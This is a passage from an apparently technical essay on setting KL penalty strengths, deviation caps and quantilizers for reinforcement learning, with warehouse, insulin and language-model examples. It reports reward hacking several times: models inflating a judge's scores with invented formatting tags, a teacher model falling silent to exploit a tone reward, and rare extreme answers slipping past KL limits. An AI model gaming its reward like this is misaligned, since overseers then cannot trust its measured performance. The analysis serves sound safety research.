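The last row is also hard to explain. With β at 0.000001 there is almost no penalty, so the model should do about as well as with none, yet its accuracy was 7.2 points lower. Kang and colleagues conclude that β was too small. But zero is smaller still and gave better results, so something other than the strength of the penalty is probably affecting accuracy. Perhaps it is chance differences between runs, and it could also account for a gain of 1.8 points. Raising the number of answers that the algorithm compares at a time from six to eight lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

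### Training with no KL term

When a program can check the answers, as in mathematics, some developers have stopped using a KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues cite the reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, two language models from 2025, as examples. The developers of Kimi K2 kept the penalty. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), those who favour dropping it consider it too conservative for training a model to reason at length. To work through long problems, a model has to learn to write quite differently from how it did before this training, and the penalty discourages any such difference.

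Removing the KL penalty sometimes changes little. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports small differences for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. The direction of the effect depended on whether correctness or a signal not directly linked to accuracy dominated the reward.

In a more revealing comparison, Ackermann and colleagues trained two models on school mathematics problems, once with a program that checked the answers and once with a small language model as the judge. The judge could see the correct answer and scored each attempt from 1 to 5. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

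| Reward | Model size (parameters) | Before training | No KL term | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Program | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the program as the checker, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger model's. With the judge, the larger model ended up far worse than before training unless it had the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues saw models get undeserved high scores from the judge by using excessive brackets and invented formatting tags.

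The β value of 0.05 was carried over from the same team's experiments with human-style preferences and was not tuned for mathematics. It did harm in the first row and prevented a collapse in the last. A different value might have done better in either case.

A program that checks answers can still reward the wrong thing. Ackermann and colleagues trained a model on a harder set of mathematics problems without any penalty. After the first 250 steps, its accuracy kept improving on the easiest questions but fell on all the harder groups. The reward was accurate for each answer, but it did not favor gains on hard questions over gains on easy ones.

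The KL term can also affect which correct answers a model gives. If every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong answer earns 0, all policies that are always correct earn the same reward, whether they use ten methods to solve a problem or repeat one. The policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so correct answers keep the proportions they had in the reference policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* describes the penalty as implicitly selecting one policy from the many that are equally good.

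### Why a more reliable reward needs a weaker penalty

No single β is best for every reward, as the poem and the sum show. If half of a model's prompts are like the poem, where the reward model prefers the wrong answer, and the rest are like the sum, the model gives the most good answers at a β of about 0.13. If 10 percent are like the poem, the best β is about 0.08. Below about 4 percent, it is best to have no penalty, because the gains on the sums outweigh all the false praise.

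That last result comes from counting every bad answer equally. If one piece of false praise did as much harm as fifty wrong sums, the penalty would be worth keeping even with a very reliable reward.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a general version of the point:

error after training ≤ C · √L

L is the reward model's mean squared error on the kind of answers it learned from. C measures how far the trained policy has moved from those answers. It equals 1 when the policy hasn't moved, and grows as the policy gives answers that were rare in the reward model's data. A small L therefore allows a larger C, and so a lower β, for the same worst-case error.

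In the poem example, suppose that false praise is really worth 0.2 instead of 1, and that the reward model learned from the reference policy's answers. Its scores are off by 0.8 on 1 percent of those answers, so √L is 0.08. At β = 0.1, C is 3.6 and the bound is 0.29. At β = 0.05, C is 9.7 and the bound is 0.77. The actual errors nearly equal these bounds. The reward model looked accurate before training, but it is badly wrong about the answers the trained model gives.

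*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that a KL penalty limits how much a policy changes, but not in which direction. The penalty keeps exploitation of the reward rare only if the reference policy rarely exploits it and the divergence is small. If the reference policy had praised the bad poem 10 percent of the time instead of 1 percent, β = 0.2 would have allowed false praise in 45 percent of answers rather than 7 percent.

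The results on school mathematics can be used for a rough double reversal test of training with no penalty. Suppose a team is training the smaller model with the checking program and no KL term. The program breaks, so the team uses the judge for a few months and adds a penalty of β = 0.05, which seems to help slightly. When the program works again, the model reaches 52.1 percent without the penalty and 44.2 percent with it. If the months with the judge have had no lasting effect on the model, the team should go back to no penalty, and its original setting passes the test.

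For the larger model, the penalty is essential while the judge is in use. After the repair, accuracy is 72.9 percent without the penalty and 72.4 percent with it, but with one run each, the difference is too small to show whether the penalty affects accuracy. A team would still have a reason besides habit to keep the penalty, since it would give up perhaps half a point of accuracy for protection against the next failure of the checker.

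## Deviation budgets and strengths derived from a bound on harm

A sweep finds a good penalty strength for one reward and one task, so a team may have to repeat it when either changes. A deviation budget avoids some of this work because a cap on departure doesn't depend on the scale of the reward. Some researchers have also tried to calculate a setting from how much harm people will accept or how closely the proxy follows the true objective.

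### When a cap and a penalty agree

Suppose the warehouse company drops its penalty and caps the robot at c changed aisles. Each extra aisle adds a to the robot's reward, so it changes exactly c. To find the penalty that would have the same effect, attach a multiplier λ to the cap, using the same distance measure x²/2:

ax − λ(x²/2 − c²/2)

This is highest at x = a/λ, which equals c when λ = a/c. With a = 1, a cap of 5 matches λ = 0.2. The multiplier is also the extra reward the robot could earn per unit of distance if the company loosened the cap slightly.

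When the faulty scanner doubles a, a team with a penalty has to double λ, but a team with a cap can leave the cap unchanged. The cap also stays the same if parcels really have become twice as valuable. The table compares the two designs in both cases.

| What doubles | Penalty, λ = 0.2 | Cap of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the recorded reward | 10 aisles, true value 0 | 5 aisles, true value 1.25 |
| The recorded reward and the real benefit | 10 aisles, true value 5 | 5 aisles, true value 3.75 |

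A cap is better than a penalty when the reward changes for a bad reason and worse when it changes for a good one. The capped robot would also rearrange five aisles for almost no reward, because departure within the budget carries no penalty.

The same holds for language models. In the yes-or-no example, where yes earns 1 and the reference policy gives each answer half the time, a cap of 0.37 on the KL divergence lets the model answer yes up to 90 percent of the time. A penalty with β of about 0.46 produces the same rate. If the reward for yes doubles, the capped model stays at 90 percent, while the penalized model rises to almost 99 percent.

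Cohen, Bengio and colleagues encountered this difference when they trained a language model for *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024). A fixed KL penalty stopped restraining the model once it had found a strategy with a high enough reward. When they made the penalty strong enough to prevent that, the model never started to learn. They switched to a cap on the total divergence over a conversation.

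Engineers can also combine the two. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) notes that they often adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. The final value of β is then a result of training, so the reversal test should apply to the target.

### A fault in the measure of departure

An error in the reward doesn't change how much departure a cap allows, but an error in the measure of departure does. Suppose the robot's counter records only half the aisles the robot changes. A robot with a cap of 10 will then change 20 aisles unless the company lowers the cap to 5. The table shows how this fault affects two teams, one with a cap of 10 and the other with a cap of 5.

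| Situation | First team: cap | Real aisles | True value | Second team: cap | Real aisles | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Fault, cap unchanged | 10 | 20 | −10 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Fault, cap halved | 5 | 10 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 1.25 |
| After repair, new cap kept | 5 | 5 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.94 |
| After repair, old cap restored | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1.25 |

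After the repair, the first team gets 1.25 if it keeps the cap of 5 and nothing if it restores 10, so its original cap was too loose. The second team does better if it restores its cap of 5. To find out whether a cap is too tight, a team has to imagine a counter that records every changed aisle twice. A team with a cap of 2.5 would then raise it to 5, and would have reason to keep it there after the repair.

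A penalty is vulnerable to a faulty counter as well as a faulty scanner. The warehouse penalty depends on the square of the count, so if the counter records only half the changed aisles, the penalty falls to a quarter. At λ = 0.2 the robot would then change 20 aisles instead of 5, while a robot with a cap of 5 would change 10.

Real measures of departure can fail in a similar way. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a system to give insulin to simulated patients with diabetes, using a proxy reward that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. At each moment, the system's doses were close to the familiar policy's and only slightly lower on average, but the small reductions added up and moved the patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The departure is therefore small when measured by doses but large when measured by glucose levels. The designers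 have to change the measure because no repair is coming in this case.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a design whose setting, q, comes with a limit on expected harm. A quantilizer starts from a familiar distribution of actions, such as the actions people usually take, weighted by how often they take them. It ranks these actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. At q = 1 it imitates the familiar distribution, and as q approaches 0 it comes close to maximizing the reward.

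Suppose a company has a record of 10,000 warehouse layouts that managers have used, and five of them block a fire exit. A layout picked at random blocks an exit 0.05 percent of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 ranks the layouts by packing speed and picks at random from the fastest 100. At worst, all five dangerous layouts are among those 100, and the quantilizer blocks an exit 5 percent of the time, which is 100 times as often. A system that always picked the fastest layout might block an exit every time.

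The general argument takes two steps. Let F(a) be the probability of action a under the familiar distribution and S(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards everything outside the best fraction q and scales up what is left by 1/q, so for every action:

S(a) ≤ F(a)/q

Now let h(a) be the harm that action a causes, which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

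Σ S(a)·h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ F(a)·h(a)

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the familiar distribution, or 100 times at q = 0.01. This limit holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, adds that no other strategy with the same limit on harm earns more expected reward. A strategy that keeps this limit for every possible kind of harm can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the familiar distribution, and the quantilizer already raises the best actions to that maximum.

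A quantilizer is thus a kind of deviation budget that limits each action separately, whereas a KL budget limits only an average. The 0.01-quantilizer has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6, from the familiar distribution. If people take an action once in a million times, the quantilizer takes it at most once in 10,000 times. A system with a KL budget of 4.6 could take it 38 percent of the time, as long as it otherwise behaved as people do.

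The bound would still allow a blocked exit every time if 1 percent of the familiar layouts blocked one, because those layouts could fill the top 1 percent. Repeated decisions also weaken the guarantee, as MIRI points out. Suppose a harm occurs only after one particular sequence of six actions. A system that quantilizes each action separately at q = 0.1 could make that sequence 10⁶ times as likely. Quantilizing the whole sequence as a single choice would limit the factor to 10, but the system would then have to plan all six actions together. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions and gives a reasonably fast algorithm, assuming that the harms are independent.

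Another difficulty is finding a familiar distribution that deserves trust. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples, one of them rotten, and asks where "trusted" distributions come from. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design someone could build. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also argues that weakening optimization restricts a system's planning everywhere, even where there is no danger, and does not expect the added safety to be worth the restriction.

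### Calculating the best q

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, shows how the bound can lead to a particular value of q. Suppose the proxy reward leaves out some harms, and over familiar actions these average at most k. For a q-quantilizer, the true value is then at least:

(average proxy reward of the best fraction q) − k/q

A smaller q raises the proxy reward, but also the harm that the proxy reward may not reflect. In an invented example, the proxy rewards of familiar actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the best fraction q of those actions has an average proxy reward of 1 − q/2. The table uses k = 0.005.

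| q | Average proxy reward | Largest hidden harm | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.025 | 0.875 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.1 | 0.875 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.495 |

The best q for the guarantee is 0.1, and a designer who chose it could give the explanation Bostrom and Ord ask for by saying exactly why both 0.05 and 0.2 would be worse. The best q depends on k, but not very sensitively. In this example it is √(2k), so a designer who underestimates k by a factor of four picks a q half as large as it should be.

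The argument also assumes that the proxy never leaves out benefits. Suppose half of the familiar actions have a hidden harm of 0.3 and the other half have a hidden benefit of 0.3. The average is zero, so k = 0 and the formula gives a harm bound of zero at every q. But the actions with the highest proxy rewards might all be harmful. Carey proves that if hidden benefits are unlimited but hidden harms are limited, the best guarantee comes from either full optimization or pure imitation, never from a q in between. If both are unlimited, only imitation gives any guarantee. A designer who defends q = 0.1 with this kind of argument therefore has to defend an assumption about which errors the proxy can make.

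Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a jumping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, and the system trained to maximize that reward leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximizing system on all three tasks, but their results against plain imitation were weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than imitation on the jumping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. One of these was a pinball game, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. Carey points out that the systems learned from a limited number of human demonstrations and only approximated a true quantilizer, so they could fall short of the guarantee.

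### A penalty strength from a correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues derive a penalty strength from the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward. They measure r over the situations and actions that occur under a familiar "base policy". Their example of a reasonable proxy is average traffic speed, since higher speeds go with shorter journeys when people drive normally. But a system trained to maximize average speed learned to block highway on-ramps, which kept traffic on the highway fast and left everyone on the ramps waiting.

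Let J(π, R) be the average true reward of a new policy π, and J(π, R̃) its average proxy reward. The standard deviations σ and σ̃ describe how much the true reward and the proxy vary under the base policy π₀. Their theorem is:

[J(π, R) − J(π₀, R)] / σ ≥ (1/r) · { [J(π, R̃) − J(π₀, R̃)] / σ̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²) }

The left side is the improvement in true reward, which the designer can't observe in training. The right side contains the improvement in proxy reward and a measure of departure, χ² (chi-squared). χ² compares how often each situation and action occurs under the new policy with how often it occurs under the base policy. It is the ratio of the first frequency to the second, averaged over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. The theorem covers only policies that never do anything the base policy would never do.

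The factor √(1 − r²) measures how much of the proxy has nothing to do with the true reward. Rescale both rewards so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 under the base policy, and call them Z (true) and Z̃ (proxy). The best guess at Z̃ from Z is rZ, which leaves an error of Z̃ − rZ. The variance of this error is:

1 + r² − 2r · r = 1 − r²

The error Z̃ − rZ averages zero under the base policy, but a new policy can put more weight on cases where it is large. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average can move by at most the standard deviation of the error times √χ². The average error under the new policy is therefore at most √((1 − r²) · χ²), and rearranging this gives the theorem.

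To get the best guarantee, the designer should train the system to maximize the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where:

λ = σ̃ · √(1 − r²)

At r = 0.5 the square root is √0.75, or about 0.87. At r = 0.9 it is √0.19, or about 0.44, so the better proxy needs about half the penalty. Suppose a new policy raises the proxy reward by 1.2 standard deviations and √χ² is 2. At r = 0.9, the true reward must have risen by at least (1.2 − 0.87)/0.9, or about 0.36 standard deviations. At r = 0.5, the bound is (1.2 − 1.73)/0.5, or about −1.1, so the true reward may have fallen.

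Because λ is proportional to σ̃, recording the reward in cents instead of dollars makes λ a hundred times larger, whereas an inherited coefficient would stay the same. When the proxy is poor, λ is not very sensitive to r, changing by only 13 percent between r = 0.1 and r = 0.5. It is more sensitive when the proxy is good, and raising r from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts λ by two-thirds.

A policy that maximizes the guarantee can't do worse than the base policy, because staying with the base policy already guarantees a change of zero. But Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where a better policy exists and the guarantee never rises above zero. A smaller λ might then find the better policy, though nothing would guarantee an improvement. The formula applies to √χ², not the KL divergence, so it can't justify β = 0.1 in ordinary language-model training. Laidlaw and colleagues say it is "less clear theoretically"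 how to set a KL coefficient, and they tried a wider range of values for it.

The experiments trained systems at many penalty strengths and compared the best result for each type of penalty. With the insulin system, the familiar policy had a true score of −72.6 (higher is better), and training without a penalty lowered it to −599. The usual KL penalty, which compares doses, brought it back to −73.4, no better than the familiar policy. A χ² penalty on situations and actions together reached −47.6, not far from the −43.4 of a system trained on the true reward itself. On a language model, where a larger reward model stood in for the true reward, the difference was small. The score was 16.94 with χ² and 16.81 with KL, against 16.37 for the familiar policy. These results support using χ² as the measure, but they are weaker evidence for the formula, because the scores come from the best strength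 in each sweep rather than one calculated in advance.

### Penalty strength as a belief about the reward

Turner and colleagues treat λ as an expression of doubt about the reward, and the formula measures that doubt by r. A designer who believes the proxy is perfect sets r = 1, which makes λ zero.

β can be read in a similar way. According to *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), training with a KL penalty amounts to updating a belief, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. β then sets how strongly each point of reward counts as evidence. If one answer scores 0.4 higher than another, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by 1.5 when β = 1 and by 55 when β = 0.1.

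A team can ask whether it believes this. Suppose people have compared many pairs of answers whose rewards differ by 0.4, and the higher-scoring answer was really better in 80 percent of them. Those 4-to-1 odds would correspond to a β of about 0.29. A team that uses a β of 0.1 is trusting the reward far more than these comparisons support. This is only a rough guide, because it treats training as expressing a belief about which answer is better, while the team may care more about avoiding a few terrible answers.

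### Does a derivation answer the reversal test?

A derivation supplies the reason the reversal test requires, and that reason doesn't depend on which value was already in the configuration file. But the numbers used in the derivation then need justifying too. In Taylor's bound, the designer still has to choose q. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which applies quantilizing to systems with unreliable rewards, takes the threshold as given and doesn't settle how a system could set it on its own.

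The company with the fire exits might accept at most a 1 percent chance of a blocked exit. Since 0.05 percent of familiar layouts block one, q must be at least 0.05. But the company may have no reason other than habit for choosing 1 percent rather than half or double that.

The double reversal test can help check whether the company set the right limit on risk. Suppose a renovation temporarily doubles the share of familiar layouts that block an exit, and the company raises q from 0.05 to 0.1 to keep the risk at 1 percent or less. When the renovation ends, keeping q at 0.1 would limit the risk to half a percent, in exchange for slightly slower layouts. If the company would rather keep q at 0.1, then 1 percent was more risk than it wanted to take, and its original q was too small.

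Other inputs are factual but hard to measure. If inspectors check 3,000 familiar layouts at random and find no blocked exits, the true rate of blocked exits could still be about 0.1 percent. A 0.01-quantilizer might then block an exit 10 percent of the time.

The correlation r has the same weakness. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward in all but one of every 10,000 familiar actions, and the exception does harm equal to 100 standard deviations of the proxy. The real correlation is about 0.7, so λ should be about 0.7 times σ̃. A team that scores 1,000 familiar actions has a 90 percent chance of seeing no harmful ones, in which case it would calculate r = 1 and remove the penalty. The theorem does cover unfamiliar behaviour, but only if the team has the right value of r.

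The people who score those actions can also be biased towards the familiar. If they mark down every good but unusual action, the proxy will look less reliable than it is and λ will come out too high. Still, an argument about r is easier to settle than one about λ, because people can check r by scoring more actions.

### When the reward can be wildly wrong

With some rewards, no KL penalty is strong enough. Kwa and colleagues treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and study how often the error is extreme. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a new policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

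It does this by behaving normally almost all the time and very rarely giving an answer that mistakenly receives an enormous reward. In an invented example, a model raises its average reward by 10 using answers with a reward of t. The table compares two cases. In the heavy-tailed case, the reference policy gives such an answer with probability 1/t³, and in the light-tailed case, it does so with probability e⁻ᵗ.

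| Reward t of the extreme answer | How often the model gives it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the model can make the same gain with almost no penalty by using a more extreme answer. Even at β = 1,000, it loses only 0.3 of its gain of 10, and a larger t would reduce that loss further. A cap on the divergence doesn't help either. The model is hardly more useful than the reference policy, since nearly all of its answers are the same. In the light-tailed case, the divergence stays near 10, so a moderate penalty removes the incentive.

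A different measure of departure can also help. In the heavy-tailed example, √χ² is about 316 in the first row and 10,000 in the second, so the penalty from *Correlated Proxies* grows as the answers become more extreme. But that penalty requires the rewards to have finite variance, because r is otherwise undefined.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward of the best policy grows without limit as β falls towards zero. A designer who accepted these assumptions would have no reason to stop at any β above zero, so every such setting would fail the reversal test. But Kwa and colleagues think independence probably doesn't hold in practice, and the drop in quality that Gao and colleagues measured also suggests that it doesn't.

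Kwa and colleagues also examined two open-source reward models, found that the rewards looked light-tailed, and searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. If a policy gave the highest-reward sequence they found as 1 percent of its answers, the average reward would rise by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of about 13. That is reassuring for those two models, but a search can miss extreme answers, and Kwa and colleagues warn that future rewards may have heavier tails. They also say that a policy of rare, extreme answers is only one of many that earn a high reward, and that training may not find it. Capping the reward addresses the problem directly, and adjusting β is no substitute for a cap.

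### When the reference policy is an imperfect copy

A KL penalty keeps a model close to its reference policy, but in language-model training that policy is usually a model trained to imitate people. Cohen and colleagues show that staying close to the imitation doesn't ensure staying close to the people. Suppose the people would never take a forbidden action, but the imitation gives it a probability of 0.5 percent because its training data were too limited to rule it out. The people's KL divergence from the imitation is only 0.005. A new model that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

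Quantilizers inherit the same problem. If the familiar distribution comes from this imitation, a 0.01-quantilizer could take the forbidden action half the time.

Cohen and colleagues argue that the gap is widest in new situations. When a situation is absent from its training data, a careful imitator has to assign some probability to many kinds of behaviour, especially simple ones, because the data don't show what people would do. A model optimized for reward can wait until something unprecedented happens, then switch to a simple strategy that the imitator hasn't ruled out. The switch incurs a KL penalty once, and continuing the strategy adds very little. They prove this for an idealized imitator that considers every possible computer program. For that imitator, the KL budget that would prevent the switch grows extraordinarily slowly with more training data. Real language models are much cruder,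 so the proof doesn't apply to them directly.

They looked for the same pattern in a real model, which they trained to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded when the student's replies had a positive tone. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a KL budget of 20 for the whole conversation, the model learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing either. The first few silences used much of the budget, and staying silent after that used very little more. With a budget of 10, the model stayed silent less consistently.

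A language model that compared the transcripts preferred the original model to the one with a budget of 20 in 89 percent of cases, and to the one with a budget of 10 in 85 percent. It preferred the model with a budget of 10 to the one with a budget of 20 in 82 percent. These results suggest that both budgets were too loose, but Cohen and colleagues tested no budget between 0 and 10, so a smaller one might have been harmless. They also did only seven training runs, and discarded one because the model hadn't learned to earn much reward.

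A budget of 10 lets a model permanently adopt a behaviour that the reference policy would show in about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep silent when a student says something like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the model's departure from real teachers was greater than 10 even though its measured departure was not. The measurement would then be wrong, as with the broken counter, but by an unknown amount. Making the conversation longer without raising the total budget didn't make the silences any rarer, so a budget that is small per word can still allow a complete change of behaviour.

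They propose changing the reference policy instead of the budget. Their cautious imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the people it learned from and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it, so an action with zero probability under one model is ruled out. Where the models disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. As long as the correct model is in the set, a system within a KL budget of this imitator is also within that budget of the people.

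Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. The imitator also has its own setting, the threshold below which it drops a model as too unlikely. If the threshold is too high, the imitator may drop the correct model and lose the guarantee, and if it is too low, the imitator keeps so many models that it rules out nearly everything and constantly has to ask for help. The safe value depends on the probability the designer gave the correct model before seeing any data, and the designer doesn't know which model that is.

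## What evidence can justify a setting

A team that can't calculate its penalty strength usually has other reasons for keeping it. Somebody may have tuned the value already, changing it may take too much effort, or a new value may seem risky. These are three of the four replies that Bostrom and Ord allow to the reversal test. Past tuning can show that the value is good. The effort of changing it shows at most that a better value isn't worth pursuing. Risk is usually a reason to choose a different value from the current one.

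### Past tuning

Citing past tuning is the engineers' version of the evolutionary reply. Such tuning supports a coefficient only while the model, the reward and the task stay much as they were, but researchers often reuse settings more widely than that. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) write in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* that people in their field typically either inherit such settings from earlier methods or tune them for the technique they are proposing.

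Settings inherited from earlier work sometimes prove to be good choices when tested. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) introduces KLQ, an algorithm for training language models on human feedback, and compares it with PPO, the standard algorithm. The researchers took their default settings, including a KL penalty of 0.05, from a software library's version of PPO, although other people had optimized those defaults for PPO. They then tested some of these settings on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and replying in a conversation. The default learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, was a good choice for both algorithms. Another default, which controls how a reward at the end of an answer affects the earlier words, was at or near the best value for KLQ. There was some reason to expect this, because Brown and colleagues prove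 that KLQ's updates are equivalent to those of a slightly modified PPO, so the settings have much the same role in both.

The evidence about the KL penalty itself is weaker. Brown and colleagues trained models at several strengths, but the results did not rise or fall steadily with the penalty, and the researchers attribute much of the variation to noise. They also had a language model compare KLQ's answers with PPO's at each strength, using 32 prompts per task. This shows which algorithm's answers the model rated higher, but it can't show which strength produced better answers. These experiments therefore don't establish that the default of 0.05 is a good value for KLQ, though it may be.

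A much larger project found that published settings can be well short of the best. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that learn from recorded behaviour, such as robot movements and Atari games, not language models. On 49 datasets, it compared its own tuned systems with the original software, run with the developers' recommended settings or the closest available ones. The tuned systems did substantially better, and tuning also changed how the algorithms ranked. The algorithm IQL was behind BCQ with the published settings but ahead of it after tuning.

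BCQ resembles the penalties discussed here because it keeps a system close to the recorded behaviour. But Omi and colleagues tuned many settings together, so their comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the strength of this restraint. They also found a way to choose defaults that worked well across many datasets. An inherited coefficient therefore deserves more trust if someone chose it for its results on many different systems than if it worked on only one.

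### The cost of changing

Brown and colleagues trained a model with only a billion parameters, and each run took about five hours on four graphics processors, or 20 processor-hours. Testing five penalty strengths with three runs each would take 300 processor-hours. They say they couldn't run large sweeps or many repeats, which is a reasonable excuse for keeping a default setting.

The cost of changing a setting can justify keeping the default, but it isn't evidence that the default is best. Suppose the true values in the warehouse example are monthly, and retraining and retesting the robot costs 20. Moving from λ = 0.1 to 0.2 gains 1.25 a month, so recovering the cost takes 16 months. If the company plans to replace the robot in a year, it should stay at 0.1, even though 0.2 is better.

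This defence no longer applies when the company replaces the robot. It has to train the new robot whatever coefficient it chooses, so choosing 0.2 requires no extra training. AI developers replace their models often, and each replacement removes most of the reason for keeping the old coefficient. They still have to find out which coefficient is better. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a search for training settings that uses a small model in place of the full one. That may reduce the computation needed, but school mathematics experiments by Ackermann and colleagues suggest that the best penalty can depend on the size of the model.

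The person-affecting reply is almost no help to a team, because the warehouse staff exist whichever λ the company chooses. Even someone who cares only about people who will exist either way has a reason to choose the setting that serves the staff best.

### Calculating with risk

Weighing expected losses against expected gains, as Bostrom and Ord require of the argument from risk, leads to a definite number in the warehouse.

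So far the true value has been 0.5x − 0.05x², where x is the number of changed aisles. Now suppose the company doesn't know how badly a strange layout confuses the staff. The true value is 0.5x − kx², where k is 0.05 with probability 0.9 and 0.5 with probability 0.1. The average of k is:

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095

The expected true value is therefore 0.5x − 0.095x². It is highest at x = 0.5/(2 × 0.095), or about 2.6 aisles. Since the robot changes 1/λ aisles when a = 1, the best λ is 0.38.

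| λ | Aisles changed | True value if k = 0.05 | True value if k = 0.5 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 | −45 | −4.5 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.25 | −10 | 0.13 |
| 0.38 | 2.6 | 0.97 | −2.15 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

A one-in-ten chance of much worse confusion raises the best penalty strength, λ, from 0.2 to 0.38. A team at 0.2 that is worried about this risk should raise λ. A team at 1 is being more careful than the risk justifies and should lower it. If both teams cite the risk as a reason to leave λ unchanged, at least one of them is making a mistake, and in this example both are.

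In this example, the best λ is four times the average of k, so the team has to estimate the probability of the bad case as well as imagine it. If the probability of k = 0.5 is 1 percent instead of 10, the best λ is only 0.22. If it is 20 percent, the best λ is 0.56. Uncertainty can also favour a weaker penalty. If k has a 90 percent chance of being 0.05 and a 10 percent chance of being 0.005, because the staff may hardly notice the changes, the best λ is 0.18, slightly below the 0.2 that would be best if k were certain to be 0.05.

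If the company thinks losses should count for more than equal gains, it can include that risk aversion in the calculation. If it counts every loss twice, the best λ is 0.53, a particular value that it can compare with the one in its configuration file. Bostrom and Ord mention a similar concern, that there may be a morally appropriate level of risk aversion, and answer that greater intelligence would also reduce many risks. A robot that is free to change the layout might likewise reduce some risks, for example by clearing a blocked fire exit.

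### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

The calculation above treats every month alike, but it changes if the robot's work is permanent and the company expects to learn more. Suppose the robot will operate for ten months, and the company will learn k at the end of the first month. The robot scraps the old shelving as it goes, so nobody can put an aisle back.

If k turns out to be 0.05, the robot can go on to change five aisles from the second month, and a cautious start has cost little. If k is 0.5, the company has to live with every aisle already changed for nine more months. Leaving out the later months with k = 0.05, which don't depend on how the robot starts, the expected value is:

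(0.5x − 0.095x²) + 9 × 0.1 × (0.5x − 0.5x²) = 0.95x − 0.545x²

This is highest at about 0.87 aisles, so λ should be about 1.15 in the first month. That is about three times the 0.38 from the previous calculation, although the probabilities are the same.

Economists call this extra reason for caution option value. It exists only when changes are permanent and new information will arrive. If the staff could restore the old layout at no cost, the company should start at 0.38 and correct the setting later. If the company would never learn k, it should use 0.38 for all ten months, because waiting would have no benefit.

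Option value justifies a strong penalty only temporarily. There is a 90 percent chance that the company will discover that k is 0.05. It should then lower λ from 1.15 to 0.2, because the reason it gave in the first month for the stronger penalty will no longer apply. A team that defends a strong penalty in this way should be able to say what it is waiting to learn and roughly when it expects to learn it.

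The company may also have to act in order to learn. Suppose it can measure the confusion only if the robot changes at least two aisles in the first month. It should then set λ to 0.5 and change two, for an expected total of about 9.8 over the ten months, compared with less than 6.2 if it always stays below two. In this case, the value of the information makes a careful trial better than doing nothing.

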